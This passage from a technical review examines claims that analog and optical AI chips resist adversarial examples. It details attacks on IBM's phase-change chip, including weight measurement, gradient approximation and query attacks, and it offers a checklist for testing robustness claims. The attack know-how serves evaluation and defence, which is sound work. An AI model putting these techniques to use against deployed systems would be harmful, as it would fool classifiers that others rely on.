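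The success rate isn't directly comparable with robust accuracy at a fixed budget, because the method limits the number of extra pixels but appears to set no firm limit on how much each can change. Still, the comparison with the uninformed version shows that the chip's errors helped the attacker. The network's internal values stayed close to those for the original images when Lv and colleagues ran the finished images through it without device errors. The weakness they exploited was therefore largely specific to the chip, and a test on the digital copy would have missed it. *Exploiting device-level non-idealities for adversarial attacks on ReRAM-based neural networks* (McLemore, Sunbury and colleagues, 2023) also treats device errors as something an attacker can use.

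Lv and colleagues suggest defending against VADER by including the chip's deviations in adversarial training, and they report that a network trained this way resists the attack. This is more practical for a crossbar than for an OPU, because the owner has the intended weights and can measure the errors. Lammie and colleagues found that a model of their chip was about as robust as the chip itself, which suggests that an owner could do some of this training in simulation. But each chip has its own errors, so a network trained for one chip may need further training before it is equally robust on another.

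## Measurements on a phase-change memory chip

Lammie and colleagues at IBM Research in Switzerland ran an image classifier on a real analog chip and attacked it. They call this the first experimental test of the robustness claim on an analog in-memory chip. The study appeared as a preprint in November 2024 and in *Nature Communications* in February 2025. The chip was harder to attack than digital versions of the same network, even when the attack used the chip itself. How much of this is real robustness depends on details of the attacks, some of which the paper does not give.

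### How the chip stores weights and where its errors come from

The chip, called the IBM HERMES Project Chip, has 64 crossbars with 256 rows and 256 columns each, enough for about 4.2 million weights. Each weight uses four phase-change memory devices, two for positive values and two for negative ones. Each device contains a material that can switch between a crystalline state, which conducts well, and a glassy state, which conducts poorly. According to *The Role of Phase-Change Memory in Edge Computing and Analog In-Memory Computing* (2025), a device can store many levels, which an analog weight requires.

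Suppose a weight should have the value 0.50. Four kinds of error affect the result:

- Programming noise: the electrical pulses that set the device leave it at 0.54, say, and this error stays until someone programs the chip again.
- Read noise: the value fluctuates around 0.54 during use. Part of this is slow flicker (1/f noise), and part is random telegraph noise, in which the conductance jumps between levels.
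- Drift: the conductance changes gradually over hours and days.
- Output noise: the amplifiers and other circuits at the end of each column add a random error to the column's total, whatever the weights are.

Lammie and colleagues built a software model of the chip from measurements of these errors. The model draws programming noise and read noise from bell curves whose width depends on the stored value, and output noise from a bell curve of fixed width.

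In a simulation by Lammie and colleagues, drift lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 87.1% just after programming to 83.7% after a day and 80.9% after a week. Joshi and colleagues had earlier slowed this kind of decline by adjusting the network's batch normalization parameters, which rescale the values between layers and are easy to change in software.

### Training for the hardware

Hardware-aware training means training a network with simulated device errors. Rasch, Mackin and colleagues (2023) tested the method on convolutional, recurrent and transformer networks in *Hardware-aware training for large-scale and diverse deep learning inference workloads*. Klein has since extended noisy training to errors whose size changes during use, for instance with temperature.

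Lammie and colleagues trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 normally and then retrained it with random noise on the weights. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.08, a value taken from hardware measurements. The training included no adversarial images. They then compared five versions of the network:

| Version | Weights | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original, in software | Ordinary training | 88.42% |
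| Retrained, in software | Hardware-aware training | 87.80% |
| Digital accelerator, simulated | Retrained, then rounded to 4 bits | 86.56% |
| Chip model | Retrained, with simulated errors | 84.85% |
| Real chip | Retrained, programmed into the devices | 84.31% |

### The first round of attacks

The researchers attacked each version with PGD, Square Attack and OnePixel, which changes only a few pixels and uses no gradients. For each of the four versions in software, they built and tested the adversarial images on that version. For the real chip, they built the images on the chip model and ran them on the chip.

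For all three attacks, the original network was the easiest to fool. The retrained network was somewhat harder to fool, the 4-bit version harder still, and the chip the hardest. The chip model predicted the real chip's results well. The gain from retraining alone is consistent with what Joksas and colleagues later found for memristor networks. This gain doesn't require analog hardware, because the retrained weights can run on any processor.

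Square Attack and OnePixel, which don't use gradients, also had less success on the chip, so bad gradients can't be the only explanation. The attacks may still have missed adversarial examples. Both compare the network's scores before and after a change to the image, and noise in the scores can make them keep a useless change or discard a useful one. The methods section does not mention averaging repeated queries to reduce this noise.

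### What the success rate counts

The study measures the adversarial success rate, which is the share of correctly classified images that the network gets wrong after the attack. As in Gao and colleagues' simple model, this rate excludes images that a noisy network misclassifies before the attack.

In this case the distortion is probably small. Robust accuracy is the accuracy without attack multiplied by the share of correctly classified images that survive the attack. If an attack fooled the 4-bit digital version on 50% of its correctly classified images, that version's robust accuracy would be 43.3%. The chip is less accurate without attack, so its robust accuracy would be higher than 43.3% only if the attack's success rate were below 48.7%. At this level, a success rate more than 1.3 points lower on the chip would therefore be a real gain under that attack.

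Lammie and colleagues checked the measure by attacking the software network at different stages of its training. Between the 10th and the 100th pass through the data, accuracy without attack rose from 64.5% to 88.4%, while the success rate of PGD stayed at about 85 to 86%. They conclude that the measure is sufficiently independent of accuracy. But these figures imply that robust accuracy rose from 8.8% to 13.0%, an improvement that the success rate does not reflect. The check also varied the amount of training, not the amount of noise, so it provides little evidence about how the measure behaves when device errors reduce accuracy.

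Noise on the chip also biases the measure in the other direction. An image near a decision boundary may get the right label on one run and the wrong label on the next without any attack, and the measure counts this as a success for the attacker.

The paper plots the success rates of the different versions as curves, along which the number of attack iterations and the size of the allowed change increase together. Each curve summarises many attacks, but the results are hard to compare with robust accuracy at a standard budget such as 8/255. The curves also can't show whether success had stopped rising with extra iterations at a given budget, which would be a sign that the attack had run long enough.

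### Which noise protects the network

To find the source of the protection, Lammie and colleagues modified the chip model to contain only one kind of random error at a time. They added the error to either the weights or the output of each crossbar, and drew it either once, like programming noise, or repeatedly during use, like read noise. They then tuned the size of each kind of error so that each reduced the network's accuracy by the same amount. The table lists the resulting standard deviations in the model's units.

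| Error | 5% loss of accuracy | 10% loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Output, drawn once | 0.389 | 0.470 |
| Output, drawn afresh | 0.410 | 0.493 |
| Weights, drawn once | 0.123 | 0.166 |
| Weights, drawn afresh | 0.125 | 0.164 |

Output noise made the network harder to attack than weight noise did when each reduced accuracy by about 5%. The complete chip model and the real chip, which have both kinds of noise, were in between in robustness. In mixtures of the two kinds with the same accuracy loss, robustness fell roughly linearly as the share of weight noise rose.

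Their explanation is that weight noise depends on the input, while output noise does not. They conclude that input dependence and the size of the noise matter most, and that its location hardly matters. The experiment can't support the claim about location, because all the input-dependent noise was on the weights and all the input-independent noise was at the outputs. Separating the effects of location and input dependence would require another variant, such as output noise that grows with the size of the input.

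Weight noise protected less than output noise, which is a clue that the protection did not come mainly from corrupted gradients. Weight noise changes the matrix that carries the gradient backwards through a layer, while output noise leaves that matrix exact and only disturbs the values that pass through the layer. If corrupted gradients were the main source of protection, we might expect weight noise to protect more.

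More noise of either kind increased protection and reduced accuracy. Weight noise that reduced accuracy by only 1% or 2.5% gave some protection, but much less than the chip did. Matching the chip's protection with weight noise alone required a standard deviation of at least 0.125, well above the 0.08 used in training. The simulated network also became somewhat harder to attack as drift lowered its accuracy over time.

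### Why fixed errors seemed to protect as much as fresh ones

Errors sampled once and then kept fixed protected the network about as well as errors resampled each time. This is surprising because an attacker who knows the fixed error doesn't have to average out any noise.

The paper does not report whether the simulation redrew the fixed errors between building the adversarial images and testing them, and the meaning of the result depends on this. It reports the mean and spread of ten runs for each evaluation on a random platform. A spread for fixed errors suggests at least some new draws, but the researchers could have repeated either the whole attack or only the final test for each draw.

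If the researchers repeated only the final test, most of the tests used a simulated chip with different errors from the one the attacker had worked on. Fixed errors would then have the same effect as fresh ones, because the attacker could not have known either. The protection would depend on the attacker not knowing one chip's errors, and an attacker who could measure that chip would get past much of it.

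If each attack used the same errors throughout, the finding is much more interesting, because it would mean that random errors made the network harder to attack even for someone who knew them exactly. But the benefit would not depend on analog hardware in that case either. Anyone could get the same protection by adding random errors to a file of weights once and running the network on a digital processor.

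Random errors that stay fixed also have a drawback for the manufacturer, because some chips would turn out noticeably worse than others. Across 1,000 simulated repetitions, accuracy varied more with fixed errors than with changing ones, although the average was the same.

### Attacking the chip with the chip

In the most demanding tests, Lammie and colleagues assumed an attacker with full access to the chip. Roy and colleagues had used the intended weights in the backward pass of their simulated attack. On a real chip those differ from the programmed weights, so the IBM group measured the weights first. They sent 2,000 random input vectors x through each crossbar, recorded the noisy outputs ỹ, and looked for the matrix that explains them best:

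Ĝ = the matrix G that minimises Σ ‖Gx − ỹ‖

This is close to least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared errors. The rest of the attack uses BPDA, as in the simulation. At each step, the attacker runs the image through the chip, records the inputs to every layer and the final scores, and calculates the gradient in a digital copy that uses these values and the measured weights.

Programming noise gives little protection against this attack, because the measured weights already include the programming errors. Each column has up to 256 unknown weights, so 2,000 measurements give nearly eight per unknown. If the noise is independent from run to run, a copy fitted by least squares would predict a column's average output with a typical error of roughly 38% of the noise in a single run. Ten times as many measurements would reduce this to about 11%, although slow noise and drift limit what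 the attacker can gain by measuring for longer.

They also ran OnePixel, which needs only the scores, directly on the chip. Each new image in these attacks depends on the chip's output for the previous one, so the chip can't process the images in a continuous stream as it normally would. The attacks took so long that the researchers used only 1,000 test images, 100 from each class. At the chip's accuracy, about 840 of these would be correctly classified, so a success rate near 50% would have a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points. Small differences between the curves may therefore be due to chance.

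Attack images built using the real chip fooled it more often than images built using the chip model, but they succeeded less often than attacks built and tested on the 4-bit digital version. So access to the chip removed some of the protection but not all of it. In the simulations by Roy and colleagues, by contrast, an attacker with access to the crossbar removed nearly all the gain in robustness at a budget of 2/255.

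### Details that would change the conclusion

The methods section describes no averaging over repeated runs in the PGD attack. The fit averages noise out of the weights, but the layer inputs and the scores come from a single noisy run at each step. EOT would average over perhaps 20 runs of the same image at each step. The attack is slow mainly because each step must finish before the next can start. Repeated runs don't depend on each other, so the chip could process them in a stream, and the extra runs should take less time than the same number of extra steps.

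If attacks using averaged gradients worked no better, the chip's remaining protection would look more genuine, coming from changes in the network or from unpredictable noise during the final test. If they worked much better, the study would mostly have measured the difference between attacking with clean gradients and with noisy ones, since the digital version was deterministic and its attacker had clean gradients.

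The number of steps matters for a similar reason. Gao and colleagues found that PGD can also average noise across its steps, but it needs enough of them. The text does not give the range of steps for the main tests. For the check of the success rate, it lists only two steps for PGD and four for OnePixel, while Roy and colleagues used 30 steps of PGD. With so few steps on a noisy chip, the attack would have little chance to average out the noise, and a longer one might close part of the gap to the digital version.

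The tests with the chip in the loop did not include Square Attack. OnePixel is a narrower test of a gradient-free attacker because it can change only a few pixels. A long run of Square Attack on the real chip, with each query repeated, would show whether an attacker who sees only scores can do better. The run would be slow, and Lammie and colleagues point out that such an attacker can't easily correct for drift during it.

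### The case for the chip

Lammie and colleagues accept that dedicated defences may be more effective than the chip, but say that the most effective one, adversarial training, takes too much computation to use in practice. They argue that the chip's protection is an added benefit for people who would use such hardware anyway to save energy. The protection needs no extra circuits and no change to the usual training.

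Without an attack, the chip is 2.3 points less accurate than the digital version. If a user already accepts this loss to save energy, any added robustness is a bonus. Someone choosing hardware for security needs a comparison with an adversarially trained network, but none of the five versions was trained that way. Adversarial training takes a lot of computation, but only once, before deployment, and it doesn't slow the finished network.

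They also argue that an attack built on one chip is specific to it, so it would be of little use against thousands of devices. Their results support this only in part. Images built with the chip were more effective than images built with the model, so knowledge of one chip has some value. But the model contains typical errors rather than those of any one device, and images built on it worked about as well on the real chip as on the model. An attacker could therefore build images on such a model and use them against every chip of the same type. A proper test of the argument would require building images on one chip and running them on another, which the study did not do.

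Full access is also harder to get in practice than in the laboratory. The researchers read every layer's inputs and outputs through their own software, but an outsider would have to probe voltages or use a side channel, a physical signal such as power use that reveals what the chip is doing. This difficulty protects a chip in a locked server room better than one in a consumer device, which an attacker can buy and open.

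Lammie and colleagues expect the protection to shrink as devices and circuits improve. *Characterization and Programming Algorithm of Phase Change Memory Cells* (Antolini, Franchi Scarselli and colleagues, 2021), for example, studies how to choose programming pulses that reduce slow noise, drift and differences between cells, which are particularly harmful in analog computing. The IBM group suggests that future designers could keep or add some output noise on purpose, and that makers of other accelerators could do the same. But deliberately added noise is a random defence like those in software, and has to be evaluated in the same way.

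### Larger networks in simulation

The chip is too small for large networks, so Lammie and colleagues used the chip model for two further tests. One used an image classifier for iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of 10,000 plant and animal species. The classifier's accuracy was 60.1% in the original version and 57.7% on the chip model, and the chip model was again the hardest to attack with all three methods.

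The other network was RoBERTa, a language model with about 125 million parameters, roughly 30 times what the chip can hold. It had to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Without an attack, its accuracy was 82.7% on the digital version and 82.0% on the chip model. The attack used gradients to search for changes to the text, with a penalty for changing its meaning. It succeeded less often on the chip model than on the digital version.

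This extends the finding to another kind of network, but the examples in the paper show a problem with the attack. In one example, the attack turned a question about seeing historic sights and touring museums and art galleries into a garbled string of words that mentions a movie but no museums. The new text is still labeled as implying a question about visiting museums, so a classifier that changes its answer may be reading the text correctly. Some of the attack's successes are therefore not errors, and the success rates are hard to interpret for either version. The result also comes entirely from simulation, with no measurement on a chip of this size to check it against.

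### Tests on other chips

Few other attacks on physical chips appear to have been published. *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems* (2026), a survey of hardware loosely modelled on the brain, describes demonstrations on fabricated chips as limited, but only for fault injection, in which an attacker disturbs the hardware instead of the input.

An earlier test used Speck2b, a prototype chip from SynSense. It runs spiking networks, whose units communicate by short pulses, and has a built-in sensor that reports changes in brightness instead of whole pictures. *Adversarial Attacks on Spiking Convolutional Neural Networks for Event-based Vision* (2021) calculated adversarial inputs in a simulation of the network, then ran them in both the simulation and the chip. The chip's outputs differed slightly from the simulated ones because the chip stores weights less precisely and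 can process only a limited number of events per second. For simplicity, the attacks tested on the chip could add events to the recording but not remove them. Like the first round of tests at IBM, this test measured how well attacks carry over from a simulation to a chip, and the attacker never used the chip's responses to improve them.

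## How to test a claim of hardware robustness

Many defences against adversarial examples have looked strong only because their inventors tested them with weak attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences and lowered the accuracy of all of them using existing techniques. Nearly all the original papers had included an adaptive attack, meant to target the specific defence, but the researchers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

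Rando, Zhang and colleagues (*Position*, 2025) write that robustness to small input changes remains largely unsolved and that many evaluations still lack rigour. They expect progress to be even harder to measure for large language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks get past defences meant to protect language models from malicious prompts. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) criticises academic tests of such defences for using attacks that don't adapt. It recommends optimising the attack against the defence itself, much as a hardware-in-the-loop attack is optimised against the chip.

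Analog hardware is harder to test than software because it is noisy, supplies no gradients and may be slow to attack. Most of the steps are still the same as for software, and Carlini and colleagues listed them in a 2019 checklist. They warn against following it mindlessly, because a useless defence could probably pass every item, while some of the strongest defences fail some items.

### State what the attacker knows and can touch

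The first step is to write down a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Without one, Carlini and colleagues point out, there may be no experiment that could contradict the claim. For analog hardware, the statement should answer four questions:

- Does the attacker have the digital weights, including the intended weights of any crossbar?
- Can the attacker run inputs on the target device, and how many?
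- Can the attacker read or set values inside the network, or only send images and receive scores or labels?
- Can the attacker get another device of the same type?

What the attacker knows about the hardware can reverse the conclusion of a test. The crossbars simulated by Roy and colleagues gave some protection against an attacker who didn't know about them, but very little against one who used them in the attack. Carlini and colleagues see no reason to study an attacker who is unaware of the defence, because any defence should at least resist such an attacker.

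The statement should also specify that the claim is about resisting an attacker, not tolerating random errors. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding the failure, whereas an attacker searches for it deliberately.

### Run the standard attacks

Standard attacks come next because they take little compute and how they fail shows what a better attack has to fix. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) describes automatic checks for these failures, two of which need only about ten images. One detects gradients that are zero or impossible to calculate. The other compares the loss at an image with the loss at 100 random points very close to it. If the average difference is 10% or more, the gradient at a single point is a poor guide for an attack.

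An OPU would fail the first check because of its threshold and hidden matrix, and a noisy chip could fail the second. The tester would know before running the main attack whether that attack needs BPDA, averaging or both.

PGD also needs enough steps. According to Carlini and colleagues, white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet at 8/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, although an attack on one defence took a million. They recommend doubling the number of steps to see whether the attack succeeds more often, and trying at least ten random starting points. Pintor and colleagues retested a defence that combines several networks, which its inventors had attacked with ten steps of PGD. With 100 steps, its accuracy fell from 48% to 0%.

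A mistake in the attack software can also make a network look robust. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in four widely used libraries returned the last image it produced, even when only an earlier one had fooled the network. In the original test of one defence, this mistake discarded a successful image in 23% of cases. The software should return the best image instead. On a noisy chip, the tester should run that image several times before counting it as a success, because a single wrong answer may be due to chance.

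### Use the best differentiable model of the hardware

When a device has no gradients, a gradient-based attack needs a substitute in its backward pass, and a poor substitute weakens the attack. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) re-examined a defence that applies a barrage of random transformations to each image. Its inventors had claimed 24 times the robust accuracy of adversarial training, but they had tested it using PGD with approximate gradients, because many of the transformations are not differentiable. The 2022 study found this approximation ineffective and introduced a stronger attack that uses exact gradients for the transformations.

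The best available model of an OPU is the matrix used in the simulation if the OPU is simulated, or a matrix recovered from the device's readings if it is physical. The best model of a simulated crossbar is the emulator, and the best model of a real chip is a digital copy with measured weights.

Before relying on a model of the device, the tester can make small changes to a few images, use the model to predict how the loss will change, and compare the predictions with averaged measurements on the device. Pintor and colleagues also suggest counting the images that fool the model but not the device. A high count means that the model is too different from the device for the attack to be a valid test of it.

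Researchers can apply this step to their own claims. *Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers* (2025) studies classifiers whose input is the weights of a small network fitted to each image, rather than the image's pixels. Ordinary gradient attacks did little damage, but the researchers also ran BPDA, which cut robust accuracy sharply, in one case to 9% on MNIST. The paper concludes that the classifiers relied partly on obfuscated gradients but were still more robust than conventional ones.

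Attacking one component is sometimes better than computing gradients through the whole network. Tramèr and colleagues describe attacks that pick a natural image from another class and change the original image until both produce matching values at some inner layer. The bit-matching attack on an OPU works this way and needs no model of the optical layer.

### Average over noise until the results stop changing

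The number of runs needed depends on the device, so the tester can start with one run per attack step and keep doubling the number until robust accuracy stops falling. After that, averaging over more runs is unlikely to strengthen the attack.

Averaging can help an attack even if the device is not random. The k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image can switch many values on or off. Pintor and colleagues smoothed the resulting jumps in the loss by averaging over 2,000 slightly altered copies of each image. The threshold in front of an OPU also makes the loss jump, so the same method may work there.

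With a software model of the chip, a tester can separately check whether the attack can handle the noise. Carlini and colleagues recommend first fixing the randomness at a single value. If the attack still fails, it is probably not working correctly. Once it succeeds, the tester can gradually restore the noise and measure how the success rate falls.

Noise can also make the device label the same image differently on different runs. The tester should run each finished adversarial image several times and report both the average share of correct answers and the share of images that the device labels correctly every time. The second figure is the relevant one if an attacker can keep submitting the same image.

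### Train surrogates and run long query attacks

Surrogate models and query attacks don't use the device's gradient, so they can reveal adversarial examples that attacks using a poor backward pass miss. Carlini and colleagues recommend making the surrogate as similar to the target as possible, and say that images built to fool several surrogates at once transfer better. For hardware, the surrogates should be trained on the device's own scores. Training them this way produced much stronger attacks in simulations by Roy and colleagues.

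AutoAttack needs a small correction when researchers build images on a model and then run them on a chip. Pintor and colleagues point out that it returns the original image if it finds no adversarial example. The chip usually labels this unaltered image correctly, which raises its apparent robustness. The tester should instead submit the most damaging image the attack found, since that image may fool the chip even though it did not fool the model.

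Query attacks need many queries. Carlini and colleagues say that more than 100,000 for one image is not abnormal, while the hardware studies used at most 15,000. At 1,500 runs per second, a speed reported for one version of LightOn's system, the optical computation for 100,000 queries would take about 67 seconds. Repeating each query ten times to reduce noise would raise this to 11 minutes per image, or 18.5 hours for 100 images, which is slow but feasible. The tester should include at least one attack that uses only the predicted labels, because a defence has fewer ways to disrupt it.

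Athalye and colleagues recommend scoring each image by the best attack against it. If two attacks each fool half the images, but different halves, accuracy is 50% against either attack alone and 0% against an attacker who tries both.

### Warning signs of hidden gradients

If a query or transfer attack beats the white-box attack, something is wrong with the white-box attack, because a white-box attacker could use those methods too. Carlini and colleagues suggest comparing the attacks image by image, since averages can hide the problem. In Bhattacharjee and Panda's crossbar study, the transfer attack did more damage than the hardware attack, which is a sign of this problem.

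An attack with many steps should do better than FGSM, which takes only one. If it doesn't, the gradients probably point in useless directions. This is easy to confuse with convergence, in which the success rate rises and then levels off, but plotting the loss at every step usually shows the difference. Pintor and colleagues treat an attack as unfinished if the last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the best loss so far.

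A very large budget can show whether an attack works. With no limit on the changes, an attacker can turn any image into one from another class, so accuracy should fall to zero. If it stays high, the attack has missed adversarial examples that must exist. Akrout's attacks on his network trained with feedback alignment clearly failed this test. The tests of VGG-OPU stopped at budgets where it still did better than random guessing, so they can't show whether the attack could bring accuracy to zero.

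These signs show that an attack is weak, but the network may still be robust. Pintor and colleagues ran unbounded attacks on six recently published defences, found that the attacks failed on at least two of ten images for each defence, and called the evaluations unreliable. But one of the six came from the group whose models led the RobustBench leaderboard in 2021, and adversarial training has generally held up under later attacks. The right response to these signs is to improve the attack and test again.

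A network may show none of the warning signs and still not be robust, as Pintor and colleagues acknowledge. The first sign is particularly easy to miss on noisy hardware, because noise can weaken the query attacks as well as the gradient attacks.

### Why AutoAttack alone can mislead

Researchers often use AutoAttack as a standard test, but it was designed for deterministic networks with useful gradients. Pintor and colleagues ran AutoAttack's two versions of PGD on defences that other researchers had already broken, then ran attacks adapted to each defence. The table gives robust accuracy on 100 test images.

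| Defence | Original test | PGD with cross-entropy loss | PGD with scale-free loss | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random image transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |

Defensive distillation makes a network so confident that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss breaks down, although the other loss avoids this problem. Neither version of the attack averages over random transformations. JPEG compression has no useful derivative, so the researchers had to build the adversarial images on the undefended network and then try them on the defended one. A tester would do the same with a chip that has no backward pass. In the same study, an ordinary adversarially trained network kept 48% accuracy and triggered no warnings.

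AutoAttack's fourth attack, Square Attack, needs no gradients, but a single run may not be enough. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) report in *RobustBench* that AutoAttack left the k-winners-take-all defence with 18.50% accuracy, and that running Square Attack from 30 random starts reduced this to 7.40%. They have since added a warning to AutoAttack that appears when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points beyond the gradient attacks.

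RobustBench restricts which models it accepts. A model must generally have non-zero gradients, give the same output each time for the same input, and not run an optimisation loop while classifying. Croce and colleagues argue that defences which break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without improving robustness much. They acknowledge that randomness can be useful and would relax the rules if a reliable standard test became available.

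The rules exclude most of the hardware discussed here. The OPU's threshold blocks the gradient, and a noisy chip is not deterministic. Networks that settle into a steady state, such as those trained with equilibrium propagation, might break the third rule. RobustBench is also based on the assumption that the attacker knows the whole model, and its maintainers ask researchers to share the weights. Researchers could share the OPU's matrix only by measuring it first, which would remove the secrecy. Accepting defences with hidden parameters, as Cappelli and colleagues proposed, would therefore change what the leaderboard measures.

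For hardware, the tester has to design an attack by hand. Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks can't be automated. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests this by having language models write attacks that break published image defences and measuring how far each attack succeeds. The paper describes the task as hard but not intractable for the language models of early 2025. If language models become good at it, a thorough evaluation will take much less work, at least for defences that exist in software.

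Hardware groups can help human and automated testers by publishing their code, weights and a differentiable model of the device. Carlini and colleagues say that Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long re-implementing the defences of 2018 as evaluating them. Rebuilding an optical processor would be much harder for an outsider.

### Choose fair comparisons

The comparison should include a digital network with the same accuracy on unaltered images, because noise that lowers a chip's accuracy can also make it look more robust. The tester could add errors to the digital network's weights until the two accuracies match. The attacks on both networks should also be equally good, with gradients of similar quality.

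If the goal is security, the hardware also needs to be compared with adversarial training. The usual measure is robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists 98 defended networks from RobustBench on this measure, with an average robust accuracy of 53.44%. The best, a very large network named MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16, has 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% accuracy without an attack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a different network of the same basic design first, perhaps because it used an earlier version of the leaderboard.

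Claims of hardware robustness need a test like the one in *MeanSparse* (2024), which introduced the method behind the best score. The method changes an already robust network by removing small variations in its internal values. This could block gradients, so the paper also tests the method against an adaptive attack designed to get around that. On a smaller network, the attack reduced the benefit, but accuracy was still 2.0 or 3.7 points above the original 51.56%, depending on the setting.

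A late-2020 copy of the RobustBench leaderboard includes networks that are fairer to compare with a small chip than a 94-layer network is. An adversarially trained 18-layer network had 83.34% accuracy without an attack and 43.21% under AutoAttack. The IBM chip that Lammie and colleagues tested ran a different network but had nearly the same accuracy without an attack, 84.31%. An undefended network on the same leaderboard fell from 94.78% to 0.00% under AutoAttack.

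Adversarial training also has drawbacks. Bunzel found that the networks in this category were on average 7.6 points less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that adversarial training scales poorly to larger models and doesn't carry over to other kinds of attack. A chip with lower robust accuracy might still be a reasonable choice for someone who can't accept these drawbacks, if its gain in robustness holds up under a proper attack.

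### Report what the attack costs

The last step is to report how much work the attacker must do. This includes the access required, any measurements made in advance, and the number of device runs per image. Testers should also report whether the work carries over to other images and devices.

Suppose an attack takes 100 steps, averages 20 runs per step and starts from ten random points. That makes 20,000 runs per image, or 20 million for a test on 1,000 images. At 1,500 runs per second, the optical part would take 13 seconds per image and just under four hours in total. This would be inconvenient but feasible for an attacker with permanent access to the device, while a limit of a few hundred queries would rule it out.

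A graph of robust accuracy against the number of runs would be more informative than a single accuracy number. If the curve levels off well above the curve for a comparable digital network, the hardware may have made the network more robust. If the curve is still falling when the test ends, the test has shown only that the attack takes longer.

### What the main hardware studies tested

None of the four main hardware studies carried out every step. The table covers the tests in each original paper. "Partly" means a study used a weaker version of the step or applied it only in simulation. Roy and colleagues worked entirely in simulation.

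| Step | VGG-OPU (Cappelli and colleagues) | *ROPUST* (Cappelli and colleagues) | Roy and colleagues | Lammie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State what the attacker knows | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Run standard attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly: number of steps unclear |
| Use the best differentiable model | No: random matrix or DFA | Partly: real matrix in simulation | Partly: intended weights in the backward pass | Yes: measured weights |
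| Average over noise | None described | None described | Not needed: deterministic emulator | None described |
| Train surrogates on the hardware's outputs | No | No | Yes | No |
| Run long query attacks | Partly: 15,000 queries, in simulation | Partly: 5,000 queries | No: 30 queries on the crossbar | Partly: OnePixel only on the chip |
| Compare at equal clean accuracy | Yes, approximately | Yes, with one exception | No: digital network more accurate | Partly: 2.3 points apart |
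| Compare with adversarial training | No | Yes | No | No |
| Report the attacker's cost | Partly: query limits | Partly: accuracy of the matrix estimate | Partly: query limits | Partly: measurements per crossbar |
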